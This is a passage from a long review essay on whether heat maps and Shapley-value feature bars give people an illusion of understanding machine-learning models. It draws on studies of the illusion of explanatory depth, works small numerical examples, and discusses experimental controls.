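There are reasons to be careful with both results. In the ChatGPT analysis, part of the relationship is built in. If a person happens to rate zippers too high the first time, the gap between her claim and her explanation is larger, and so is her later drop, but her rating of snow is unaffected. In the other study, Wilson and Marsh had to average each student's six explanations before comparing them with the unexplained devices, which left much less information. Students who thought their explanations less complete tended to lower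 their ratings of the unexplained devices more, but the relationship narrowly missed significance (*p* = .075).

Wilson's thesis gives some support to the word "temporarily" in the two-effects model. It reports that a second session of the procedure can break the illusion again, and by more than the first. If one bad explanation permanently corrected a person's opinion of her own knowledge, the second session should have had a smaller effect.

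### What a rating drop needs beside it

Only some studies can separate the effect of explaining from that of rating twice. Fernbach and colleagues had a comparison group that listed reasons. Gaviria and Corredor's students all wrote explanations, so some unknown part of their one-point drop may come from rating a second time. Rating twice is unlikely to account for most of the drop, given how little the copying groups' ratings changed, but only a control group could show how much it contributed.

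A useful control group rates the same items with the same instructions, spends about as long on a task that requires no explaining, and then rates the items again. The researcher should compare the two groups' drops in ratings directly rather than test each for significance separately, because two nearly equal drops can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The researcher should also report how many people quit each task.

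The experiments on unexplained items suggest one more precaution, which is to have participants also rate something they don't explain, such as a can opener, before and after the task. Suppose loan officers rate how well they understand how a model scores applications, try to explain it using the feature bars, and then lower their ratings by 0.5 points, while officers who copy out a paragraph instead lower theirs by 0.2. The remaining 0.3 could mean that the bars had made the officers overconfident about the model, or that writing a poor explanation had lowered their confidence in general. If their ratings of the can opener fell by just as much, we could conclude very little about the bars from the drop.

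## Heat maps: do visible parts raise or lower the sense of understanding?

A heat map gives its viewer parts to look at. On one view, visible parts are one reason people overrate their understanding, because people think they already know what they can work out by looking. But the evidence conflicts. In Rozenblit and Keil's Studies 11 and 12, people's initial ratings of their understanding were higher for devices with more visible parts relative to hidden ones, a correlation that *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes as strong. Yet in Experiment 1 of that paper, students who could see inside a device rated their understanding of it much lower than students who couldn't.

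### Opened and closed devices

Rozenblit and Keil's correlation may have little to do with whether people can see the parts, because devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts. A can opener has a handful, while a television has many and hides nearly all of them. Someone who rates her understanding of the can opener higher may be right that it is easier to understand. Because Rozenblit and Keil compared different devices, they could not separate visibility from simplicity.

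Zemla and Corral separated them by showing the same devices in two states. They asked 329 undergraduates to rate their understanding of 41 devices, with a photograph beside each question. Of these students, 165 saw whole devices and 164 saw the parts, such as a car with its hood up or a stapler in six pieces. On a seven-point scale, ratings averaged 5.37 among students who saw whole devices and 4.22 among those who saw the parts. Those who saw the parts gave lower ratings for every device except the spray bottle, which the two groups rated almost equally, perhaps because there is little inside it to surprise anyone.

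The gap of 1.15 points is more than four times the one that mechanism statements produced in Experiment 2. The control group in that experiment rated the same devices without photographs and averaged 5.11. Ratings were 0.26 points higher than that with photographs of whole devices and 0.89 points lower with photographs of parts. The comparison is rough because different students took part in the two experiments, but it suggests that seeing the exposed parts caused most of the gap. The small rise for whole devices resembles what Cardwell and colleagues found when they showed people uninformative photos.

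Zemla and Corral showed students photographs of exposed parts so that they would rate their understanding of the mechanism instead of the function. But unfamiliar parts may have lowered the ratings by themselves, which is one reason Zemla and Corral used no photographs in Experiment 2. The photographs were also inconsistent, with some showing the parts in neat rows on a white background and others showing them lying about or still inside the device.

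Both findings can be true. The parts that Rozenblit and Keil counted as visible are ones people see whenever they use the device, such as the wheel of a can opener. Zemla and Corral's photographs exposed parts that most users never see. Familiar parts may raise people's ratings, while surprising parts may lower them. This is an inference, since neither experiment varied how familiar the parts were.

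### A see-through water gun

*Adults' Familiarity with Everyday Mechanical Objects*, Seamon's honours project at the University of Hawaii, comes closer to isolating visibility. Some people judged how well they understood a toy water gun made of clear plastic, and others judged an opaque one with the same mechanism. Seamon expected the opaque gun to produce the larger illusion of understanding, but the clear one did.

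This result agrees with Rozenblit and Keil and seems to disagree with Zemla and Corral, but Zemla and Corral recorded a single rating, while the water gun experiment measured a drop in ratings. The drop for the clear gun could be larger because people started out more confident or because they judged themselves more harshly after explaining. Only the first would mean that seeing the parts had inflated their confidence. The parts of a water gun are also few and easy to recognise, so seeing them through the clear plastic may not have surprised anyone.

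In a second stage, people chose the object they felt most confident they could explain. Seamon predicted an even larger illusion but found a smaller one, perhaps because people picked objects they really did understand. This is weak evidence because it comes from one toy and one student project, but it is the closest thing to a direct test of visible parts.

### Bicycles

People can see an object's parts and still not know where they go. In 2006 Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, gave 81 people a sketch of a bicycle with the pedals, chain and part of the frame missing. She asked them to draw in these parts and then pick the correct version of each from four pictures. Most of them rarely or never cycled, but almost everyone she tested had learned to ride.

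In the drawings, 44% of people made at least one mistake that would have severely impaired the bicycle, and 40% chose at least one wrong picture, so poor drawing skills weren't the main problem. The most common mistake was looping the chain around both wheels, which would make it stretch whenever the rider steered. Lawson told another 94 people beforehand to think about what the pedals and chain do, and 60% of them made a drawing mistake. That group had more women, who made more mistakes than men throughout the study, so the hint probably did no harm, but it doesn't seem to have helped either.

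Cycling experience and looking at a bicycle both reduced mistakes. Of 68 cycling enthusiasts, 9% made a drawing mistake, so Zemla and Corral's remark that many experts failed is too strong. When Lawson let 58 non-experts look at a real bicycle while they drew, only 16% made a mistake. The information had been available to everyone for years, but most people hadn't memorized it because they could always look.

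Lawson also asked people to rate their knowledge of how bicycles work before and after the task. Average ratings in the two non-expert groups went from 4.6 to 4.5 and from 4.2 to 4.0, and neither change was statistically significant. Someone who draws the chain around both wheels without noticing the mistake has no reason to lower her rating.

Someone who looks closely at a bicycle can follow the chain and see how the pedals turn the back wheel. Whether looking closely at a heat map similarly shows how the model works depends on what its colours stand for.

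### How a program draws the map

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, becomes 150,528 numbers. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers to produce one score for each label, and the program prints the label with the highest score, such as "kingfisher".

The simplest heat map uses the gradient of that score, which describes how the score responds to a tiny change in one of the numbers while all the others stay the same:

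gradient = change in the kingfisher score / tiny change in one pixel value

Trying the changes one at a time would mean running the network 150,528 times. Instead, the software uses the chain rule from calculus to work backwards from the score through the layers, and gets every gradient in one pass. For each pixel, it then takes the largest of the three colour gradients, ignoring their signs, and turns it into a colour.

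A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss things that matter. If the beak has already made the network nearly certain, brightening it slightly may hardly change the score. The map then leaves the beak blue, even though painting over it would change the label.

Gradient maps often look like scattered specks. A method called Grad-CAM produces the smooth red blobs that most people think of as heat maps. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, found it among the methods on which user studies of AI explanations build. It works on networks that contain filters, which are small pattern detectors that the network slides across the picture. In the last such layer, each filter fills a coarse grid, perhaps 7 squares by 7, with numbers for how strongly it responded in each area. The software first works out how much the kingfisher score would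 change if each of those numbers rose slightly. It averages the results for each filter, which gives the filter a weight, and then combines the filters:

value of a square = sum over all filters of (filter's weight × filter's response in that square)

Finally it sets negative values to zero, stretches the grid to the size of the photo and colours it in.

Suppose there are only two filters (the figures are invented). One responds to long pointed shapes and has a weight of 0.8, and the other responds to ripples and has a weight of 0.3. On the beak, their responses are 5 and 0, so the square gets 0.8 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.0. On open water, the responses are 0 and 6, which gives 1.8, so the water looks paler than the beak. At the edge of the pond, the responses are 2 and 8, which gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.0. The beak and the pond's edge are the same red, although a different filter contributed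 most to each.

### Where, but never how

Zemla and Corral's students saw the parts of a dismantled stapler, but a heat map marks parts of the picture in red and shows none of the network's filters, weights or layers. A heat map for a can opener would colour the rim of the can, where the opener works, and leave out the opener's wheel, key and handles.

The map therefore shows where and never how. In Grad-CAM the calculation does use the filters, but adding them together hides what each one contributed. In a gradient map the loss is easiest to see with a picture of only two pixels, whose values are *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. One program multiplies them, and another adds them up with different weights:

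first program: score = *a* × *b* = 3

second program: score = *a* + 3*b* − 3 = 3

In both programs the gradient is 1 for *a* and 3 for *b*, so the two maps are identical. If both pixels double in brightness, the first program's score rises to 12 and the second's to 9. Even a careful viewer could not have predicted from the map which score she would get.

Researchers can also mistake a heat map for an explanation of how a network works. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) examines small networks that tell the digits 4 and 9 apart. On a correctly labelled 4, the bright pixels lay on the upright stem and the cross-bar, and the paper takes this to confirm that the network had learned a meaningful feature. On a misclassified digit, the bright pixels had moved, and according to the paper this "clearly revealed" the mechanism of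 the failure. But the map showed only that the network had become sensitive to other pixels, not what it did with them or why the stem and cross-bar no longer mattered.

In the same paper, pruning (deleting connections that seem unimportant) removed 95% of a network's connections, yet the pruned network produced a heat map very similar to the original's. Perhaps the remaining 5% had determined nearly all of the original network's output. Even so, two networks with such different parts can evidently look the same to someone who has only their heat maps.

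Zemla and Corral's students lowered their ratings when they saw parts that they may not have recognised. A person looking at a heat map sees a beak and some water, which she knows well, and no part of the network that could puzzle her. A typical map should therefore act more like the can opener's visible wheel and raise her sense of understanding. It might lower that sense if the red falls somewhere odd, such as on a photographer's watermark, because she would then see that the program doesn't do the task as she does. Both predictions are inferences from studies of devices.

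### Scrambling the network

A heat map that doesn't show a network's mechanism may still depend on it. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to check. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until the networks had lost everything they had learned. A heat map that reflects what a network has learned should change drastically along the way.

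Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly did. They still showed crisp outlines of the object, much like the output of a program that only traces edges. A viewer could easily feel that such an outline showed what the network had learned about birds, even though the network had learned nothing about them. This effect on viewers is an inference, because the experiment compared maps with one another and didn't measure viewers' reactions.

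Later work weakened the case for the test. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of tasks confounded the original experiments and may have caused some methods to fail. For example, if every photo has one object in the middle, maps may look alike because the photos do. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Features that produce a strong response in the lower layers tend to keep contributing strongly to the output, so a sound map should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative, noise-like maps score very well on the test. Passing it is therefore poor evidence that a map is good, and failing it is weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. The test is still a useful reminder that a map can look convincing without telling the viewer much about the network.

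### What viewers feel and what they can predict

Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 papers that tested AI explanations of all kinds, including heat maps, on people. The explanations tended to make people feel they understood the model better, but their effects on objective measures, such as predicting what the model would do, were mixed. This could mean that explanations feed an illusion of understanding, or that people learned something real that the tests missed.

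Recent studies of heat maps often measure only the sense of understanding, or measure it in a way that makes the ratings hard to interpret. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision looked at gradient maps from networks trained in three ways and rated how far they agreed that each map gave them enough information to understand the model's decision. They did not have to predict anything. A student could agree because she could see which pixels mattered, or disagree because she couldn't see what the network had done with them, and her rating would not show which she had in mind.

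*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study in which 200 participants from 21 countries looked at heat maps over photos that each contained at least two different objects, and said which object the model was focusing on. Then they learned the right answer and rated how well the map helped them understand it. The first question is a sensible, objective test of whether people can read the map, but it doesn't test whether they can predict what the model would do with a new picture. Hindsight probably affected the rating, because somebody who has just learned that the answer was "dog" will find it easier to see why the red patch means dog.

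The most informative recent experiment measured people's feelings and their predictions, though it used heat maps on curves instead of photographs. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used computer-generated jagged lines so that people could not rely on what they already knew about birds or dogs. Each line contained a bump (class A) or a dip (class B) that took up 15% of its length. The rest of the line had bumps and dips of similar size, so nobody could easily find the important one unaided. Colours marked where it was. Baer and colleagues wrote the classification rule themselves instead of using a real AI, which let them control exactly how far the coloured region overlapped with the bump or dip that decided the class.

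They randomly divided 200 people into four groups, with an overlap of 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Everybody practised on 20 curves, learning after each guess what the "AI" had decided, and then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would get half right. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated, among other things, whether they understood how it worked.

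| Overlap | People | Average score on predictions | Agreed that they understood how the AI works | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69% | 59% | 14 |
| 70% | 50 | 54% | 40% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 53% | 37% | 2 |

The group with 85% overlap averaged 63%, which was neither clearly worse than the group with perfect maps nor clearly as good.

As overlap fell, the sense of understanding lasted longer than the ability to predict. With 55% overlap, people did barely better than guessing, but more than a third still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The last two columns together show that at least about 16 people in each of these three groups said they understood the AI but did not name its rule. Some of them failed for understandable reasons. In the groups with poor overlap, the colours partly covered stretches of the curve that didn't matter, so a person could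 accurately describe what she had seen and still be wrong about the AI. An abstract pattern in a jagged line is also hard to put into words.

Perfect maps did not guarantee success either. They showed people exactly where to look but not whether a bump meant A or B, which people had to learn from the practice trials. Of the 51 people with perfect maps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and many of the rest did close to chance. Only 12 of the 23 named the right rule, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. So people can learn to use a map well enough to predict a program's decisions and still be unable to say what the program does, as we would expect from Ylikoski's account of prediction and explanation.

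Of the 200 people, 23 mentioned only the heat map in their answers, writing for instance that the AI focused on "the hot areas". This small minority made the mistake that the colours invite, answering a question about how with a statement about where. The colours may also have distracted them from the curve underneath. Zemla and Corral describe research on "seductive details", interesting but irrelevant additions to a lesson. People who heard such details in a lecture on how lightning forms remembered less about the process.

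People who felt they understood tended to predict a little better when the maps were perfect (correlations for the five ratings ran from .28 to .43), but this relationship mostly vanished when the maps were imperfect. Users of a real heat map can't know how accurate it is, so they can't tell which case applies to them.

These results come from an artificial task. With photographs, people can also draw on what they know about the objects shown. Baer and colleagues review three earlier studies in which people used heat maps on pictures. In one, people often classified images correctly even when the map highlighted the wrong place, presumably because they could recognise the object themselves. In another, people predicted a model's output from heat maps, and more accurate maps did not reliably improve their predictions. On some sets of images, more accurate maps went with worse predictions.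 The third compared three ways of drawing maps, and the best one depended on whether it was judged by people's ratings, their performance or computed accuracy scores. Someone looking at a photo of a kingfisher can use her knowledge of birds in place of knowledge of the model, which may raise both her score and her confidence.

### Whether visible parts are the cause

None of these heat-map experiments shows whether the coloured regions themselves change people's sense of understanding. Everyone in Baer and colleagues' study saw a map, so we don't know how many people would have claimed to understand the AI without one. The other two 2026 studies compared one kind of map with another. Rong and colleagues' review suggests that explanations generally raise people's sense of understanding, but it pools displays that differ in many ways besides having visible parts. Among studies of devices, Seamon's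 water-gun study comes closest to isolating the effect of visible parts.

A direct test would ask people to rate how well they understand the way the classifier gets from a photo to a label. One group would see only the photo and the label. A second would also see a real heat map, and a third a heat map from a scrambled network, presented as real. A fourth would see a labelled diagram of the network's layers and filters, the closest equivalent of the dismantled stapler. If visible, familiar regions are enough to raise ratings, the scrambled map should raise them about as much as the real one, at least where the red still falls on the bird. If Zemla and Corral's result carries over to software, the diagram should lower ratings. Everyone would then explain the classifier, rate their understanding again and take a prediction test.

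## Feature bars: do names and amounts pass for a mechanism?

A heat map shows which regions affected a model's output but not how much each added. Feature bars give every input a name and an amount, and the amounts add up exactly. In the loan example, they account for the whole 25-point gap between the applicant's risk and the average. Models that work in quite different ways can produce identical bars, but an exact sum still looks much more like an account of how the model works than a red patch on a photo does.

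### Where the amounts come from

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a feature bar chart, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between this applicant's score and the average score.

The rule works as if somebody revealed the applicant's details to us one at a time. Before we know anything about her, our best guess at her score is the average. When we learn that she has made two late payments, the guess goes up, and the late payments get the credit for the rise. Then we learn about her debts, and so on until we know everything and the guess equals her actual score. An input can get more or less credit depending on what we already knew, so the rule averages over every possible order:

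Shapley value of an input = average over all orders of (expected score once we know the input − expected score just before)

Two inputs can be ordered in only 2 ways, but seven can be ordered 5,040 ways, so programs use shortcuts or estimates. In every order, the guesses start at the average and end at the actual score, so the credits always add up to the difference between the two.

### One pair of bars, two models

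Suppose a lender's program looks at two yes/no inputs. One is whether the applicant's form says she has a job, and the other is whether the tax records show one. We can write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and assume that each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other one is. (Real forms and records would agree far more often, but this keeps the arithmetic short.)

Model A adds its two inputs to count the evidence of a job. Model B scores 2 if the form and the records agree and 0 if they don't. The average score over all applicants is 1 in both models.

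Now take an applicant whose form and tax records both show a job. Both models give her a 2, which is 1 point above the average. If we reveal the form first and the records second, the guesses go like this:

| What we know | Expected score, Model A | Expected score, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| The form says she has a job | 1.5 | 1 |
| The records show one too | 2 | 2 |

In Model A, each input adds half a point. In Model B, if we reveal the form first, it doesn't help us guess whether the two will agree, so it gets no credit and the records get the full point. If we reveal the records first, the form gets the full point. Each input averages 0.5 over the two orders, so both models get the same chart, with a bar of +0.5 for the form and another of +0.5 for the records.

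Most people would take this chart to mean that having a job counts in the applicant's favour. That is right for Model A and wrong for Model B, as we can see by changing her details:

| Change | Score, Model A | Score, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| One input becomes 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both inputs become 0 | 0 | 2 |

An unemployed applicant who says so on her form gets the worst score from one model and the best from the other.

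The bars for Model B correctly give each input equal credit, since both were equally responsible for the match. But an input in Model B always adds either nothing or a full point, and the 0.5 is the average of the two. The average doesn't show that the effect of one input depends on the other.

The bars can also mislead someone who treats them as advice. Suppose another applicant's form says she has a job but the records show none. Model B scores her 0 and gives each input a bar of −0.5. If she assumes that a negative bar marks something to change, she will change both, and the form and the records will still disagree. Changing either one alone would have raised her score to 2.

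Looking at more than one applicant helps. For someone with no job on the form or in the records, both bars are −0.5 in Model A and +0.5 in Model B. With two yes/no inputs there are only four kinds of applicant, so a patient user could compare them all and work out both rules. Real models have more inputs, so there are more kinds of applicant to compare.

### A loan table with coloured cells

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, ran the illusion procedure on a display of Shapley values. Participants played lenders on a fictional peer-to-peer platform. A random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees (100 here), predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven inputs, such as credit history and number of dependents. Five of the inputs had two possible values, one had three and one had four, so 384 different borrowers were possible.

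The participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a spreadsheet-like table. The software coloured a cell red if its value raised the borrower's risk above the average of 32% and blue if the value lowered the risk, with a stronger colour for a larger effect. Pointing at a cell showed how large the effect was. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. The table was in effect 16 feature bar charts drawn as colours. Participants could also load another 16 requests, or make up a borrower and see the prediction, so they had a better chance of noticing how inputs work together than somebody with a single chart.

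Chromik and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's seven-point scale. A person at level 1 thinks she can name the inputs and say what the model predicts. At level 4 she thinks she understands the relative importance of the inputs, and at level 7 how much individual values count and how they might interact. Forty people from a university mailing list did the study on a video call supervised by a moderator, and another 107, nearly all of them graduates, did it online by themselves.

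The online group first spent five minutes with the predictions alone and rated how well they understood the model. Then everyone explored the coloured table for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions, answered eight prediction questions, and saw their results next to the model's answers. They rated their understanding after each step.

| Rating given after | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
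|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the coloured table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Ratings fell significantly in both groups between exploring the table and seeing the results, and Chromik and colleagues conclude that the illusion applies to people who use Shapley explanations. But the ratings fell at different points. The supervised group lowered their ratings by 0.65 points after writing an explanation, close to the 0.69-point drop among Wilson and Marsh's students when they explained household devices. The online group lowered theirs by only 0.14 points at that step, which was not significant. Their ratings fell mainly at the end, by 0.99 points, after they learned how many of the eight predictions they had got right.

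Chromik and colleagues think that the online group relied on quick impressions and so missed the gaps in their knowledge. That group did work faster. On average, they spent 3.8 minutes exploring the table, compared with 9.8 in the supervised group, and 6.7 minutes on the explanation, compared with 10.9.

The prediction questions are the most revealing step because they didn't significantly lower either group's ratings. A person who can't explain how a zipper's teeth lock tends to notice when she gets stuck, but someone who wrongly guesses that a borrower's risk is between 41% and 60% can't tell that she is wrong until she sees the results. After seeing theirs, people in the online group lowered their ratings even when they had got 5 of the 8 questions right, so they must have expected to do better.

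### No group that only re-rated

Neither study had a group that rated its understanding more than once without explaining anything, so the drops include any decline caused by rating again. That decline could account for the online group's whole drop of 0.14, which is about the same as the 0.15 and 0.19 that the copying groups lost in the experiments by Meyers et al. The supervised group's drop of 0.65 is several times larger, so rating twice is unlikely to account for all of it, although a moderator's presence may also have made people more modest about their explanations.

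The cause of the rise from 4.33 to 4.75 is uncertain for a similar reason. Chromik and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the Shapley colours made people feel they understood more. But everyone saw the plain predictions before the colours, so they had spent longer with the model by the second rating. A group that saw the uncoloured table twice would have shown how much of the 0.42-point rise came from the extra time.

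The starting rating of 4.33 is also surprisingly high. After five minutes with names, values and predictions but no explanation, online participants claimed, on average, to understand slightly more than the relative importance of the inputs. Their average rating was lower after they saw the test results, although by then they had also seen the Shapley values.

It is harder to say whether 4.75 was too high. The table shows the relative importance of inputs, so by the scale's definitions a 4 could be a fair rating for someone who had studied it well. The prediction test is a separate check on understanding. On average, the supervised group got 2.85 of the 8 questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing, so both groups had learned something, though not much. Nobody took the test after seeing only the plain predictions, so we can't tell whether the colours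 helped.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked. They looked for rules in the amounts that always apply, and when a cell broke a rule, they tried to explain why. All six realised that the inputs interact, but they often overestimated or underestimated how strongly. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another input, such as gender, also affected the result. Some assumed that increasing an input must always move the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

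These participants had little practical experience with AI, but expertise may not help much. According to Chromik and colleagues, a study by Kaur and colleagues found that even data scientists took such charts at face value and failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model.

### Reading what isn't there

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, directly measured how much people read into an explanation beyond what it contains. They showed 200 people in the UK four explanations of programs that use biomarkers such as glucose and insulin to predict whether somebody is at high risk of a chronic disease. The programs were simple enough that the researchers could guarantee every explanation was accurate, so any misunderstanding came from the reader.

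One explanation was a bar chart of how important each biomarker was to the model overall. The bars were not Shapley values for one patient, and they did not show whether a biomarker raised or lowered the prediction. Another was a decision surface, a coloured map of how one patient's prediction would change if two of her biomarkers changed. The third was a counterfactual, a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter her prediction. The last was the model itself, drawn as a decision tree or written as an equation with a table of weights.

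For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement true or false, but not the second. After the importance bars, for instance, one of the statements that participants could not infer was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase her predicted risk. The bars showed how much the model relied on BMI but not whether a higher BMI raised or lowered the predicted risk.

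| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Recognised what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance bars | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the regression coefficients Xuan and colleagues report.) Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. For every display except the counterfactual, people noticed that the information was missing less often than that.

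Some participants may have answered from what they know about diabetes. A person who has heard that being overweight raises the risk will find the statement about BMI obviously true, and may not check whether the chart shows it. The banker makes the same mistake when she uses her knowledge of loans to rate her understanding of the lender's model. This explanation of the participants' answers is an inference, because nobody asked them for their reasons.

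People who wrongly thought the importance bars settled the second statement were also more confident in their answer than those who saw that the bars didn't. This was the only display for which average confidence didn't differ detectably between what the chart showed and what it left out. The least confident quarter of participants chose "cannot infer", the right answer here, only slightly more often than everyone else (1.95 times against 1.88, out of eight), so the lower confidence of people who answered correctly doesn't seem to come from unsure people choosing that option.

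Participants also rated the importance bars and the decision surface as easy to understand and detailed enough. They found the model itself hard to understand and not detailed enough, although it left nothing out. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this was because people couldn't use details they didn't understand.

From this they conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading, but the evidence is mixed. The counterfactual fits this conclusion, since people found it hard and over-read it less than any other explanation. People also found the model itself hard, yet they over-read it about as often as the easy displays, and the difference between it and the importance bars was not statistically significant. So a display can be difficult without making people more careful about what it leaves out.

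### Adding a second explanation

If people guess at what one explanation leaves out, a second explanation could supply the missing information. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose choosing pairs of explanations for this purpose. The designer first lists what an explanation shows and what it leaves out. Bars that explain a single prediction leave out how inputs interact and how important each one is to the model overall. The designer then picks a second explanation that addresses the most likely misreading, adds new information, and shares enough with the first for people to connect the two.

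Their example is a program that predicts heart attack risk. The bars show that cholesterol contributes most, so a patient may think lowering her cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual might show that a small reduction in blood pressure combined with more exercise would change the prediction. Without the bars to correct her, she could conclude from the counterfactual that blood pressure and exercise matter most.

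The proposal would work on the two job models. The smallest change that brings the applicant's score down to 0 involves both inputs for Model A but only one for Model B, so anyone who saw these counterfactuals beside the identical bars would know that the models differ.

The proposal also includes a formula for the new information that a second explanation *Y* adds to a first explanation *X*:

gain = information in *Y* − information shared by *X* and *Y*

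The symbols resemble those of information theory but have no fixed unit. Either the length of an explanation or the number of new concepts in it could serve as the measure, and the two could rank the same pair differently. The 2025 paper didn't test any pairs on users.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, later found that putting explanations side by side was not enough. They interviewed nine people with no machine learning training about a program that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. An applicant they called Alex had scored 31, and the interviewees saw Shapley bars for his score, a counterfactual, and curves showing how it would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same.

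All nine read correctly from the bars which inputs mattered most and whether each helped or hurt. But four also thought the bars showed what would happen if an input increased. One reasoned that three inputs "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". Three people used the bars to decide what Alex should change, as the applicant with the mismatched form might.

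Then the interviewees saw all three explanations at once. Together these answered every question, but most interviewees picked a favourite and used it for everything. They treated the others as confirmation if they seemed to agree and ignored them if they didn't. Next they talked to a chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable explanation, but their misreadings often persisted. The chatbot never told them why the explanation they had started with couldn't answer the question.

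Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that points out when somebody asks for information the current explanation doesn't contain, gives the reason, and then offers an explanation that does contain it. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, both for feature bars and for the curves. Nine interviews are too few to show how common any of the misreadings are, but the larger study suggests that people can learn the limits of a chart if they are told at the moment they go beyond them.

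### Feeling able to predict

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) compared bar charts with heat maps of the same amounts. The experiment used a program that judges whether a restaurant review is positive by looking up a score for each word and adding the scores. The program makes predictable mistakes, such as failing to account for "not". Participants saw 20 short reviews with the program's verdicts. Some also saw a bar chart of how much each word had counted, some saw the words shaded by the same amounts, and others saw no explanation. Everyone then predicted the program's verdicts on new sentences and rated its predictability on a six-item questionnaire.

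People who saw the shaded words found the program more predictable than people who saw the bars did, but the type of explanation made no detectable difference to how many verdicts they predicted correctly. With only 25 people in each version of the display, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The bars also showed only how much a word counted, not whether it counted for or against the restaurant, which makes a verdict hard to predict.

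In other versions of the program, Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the word scores. People predicted those versions less accurately but didn't feel less able to predict them. Across all 200 participants, the correlation between how able people felt to predict the program and how well they predicted it was 0.05. In a more flexible statistical model, though, people who felt more able did predict moderately better.

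*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) looked at loan decisions and found that people reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. Their ratings of how well they understood the loan information did not differ, so in this study the type of explanation seems to have affected how well people felt they understood the explanation, but not the loan information.

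Feature bars have sometimes helped people predict a model's output. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found that LIME, which like Shapley values credits each input with an amount, improved people's predictions on tables of data. This was one of the few clear improvements they found, and people's ratings of the explanations didn't indicate which ones had helped. Cheng and colleagues tested displays for a university admissions algorithm. According to Xuan and colleagues, a display that revealed the algorithm's workings improved people's tested understanding but not their sense of understanding, which is the opposite of the illusion. Letting people change the inputs and watch the result also improved tested understanding, and Rong and colleagues found that interactive explanations tend to help.

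Bars should help most when a model roughly adds up its inputs, as Model A does. An input's bar then stays the same whatever the other inputs are, so a person can apply it to the next case. In Model B, a person can't use one applicant's bar to judge the next applicant. This follows from the arithmetic, but no study described here has compared users of the two kinds of model.

### Names, summary or ease

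The second view is that people recognize "income" and "late payments" on a chart and mistake knowing what those are for understanding the model. The best evidence for this is the online group's rating of 4.33 before they had seen any Shapley values. But they had been instructed that being able to name the inputs deserves only a 1, and they may also have learned something from 16 real predictions. Familiar names also can't explain the differences between displays, because the decision trees and equations in the diagnosis study contained the same biomarkers as the importance bars, yet people found the trees and equations hard.

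Chromik and colleagues favour an explanation from the first view, that people who understand one level of analysis think they also understand the level below. The bars summarise what each input contributed, and people assume they also know how the inputs combine. This fits the mistakes people make. They usually read the chart correctly, then add a direction, a piece of advice or a general rule that depends on details the summary leaves out. But the explanation doesn't easily account for why people also over-read the full model, which isn't a summary. And nobody has compared what people think they know about interactions before and after seeing the bars.

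Ease, from the third view, best explains why some displays feel better than others. Schuff and colleagues' shaded words and bars showed the same amounts, so the difference in how predictable the program felt must have come from the form of the display. Shading on a word is probably easier to read than a bar that has to be matched to its word, but they didn't measure ease. In the diagnosis study, the explanations people found easy were also the ones they read most accurately, so that feeling was partly justified. Ease also doesn't explain why people who read too much into a chart so often add the same few things.

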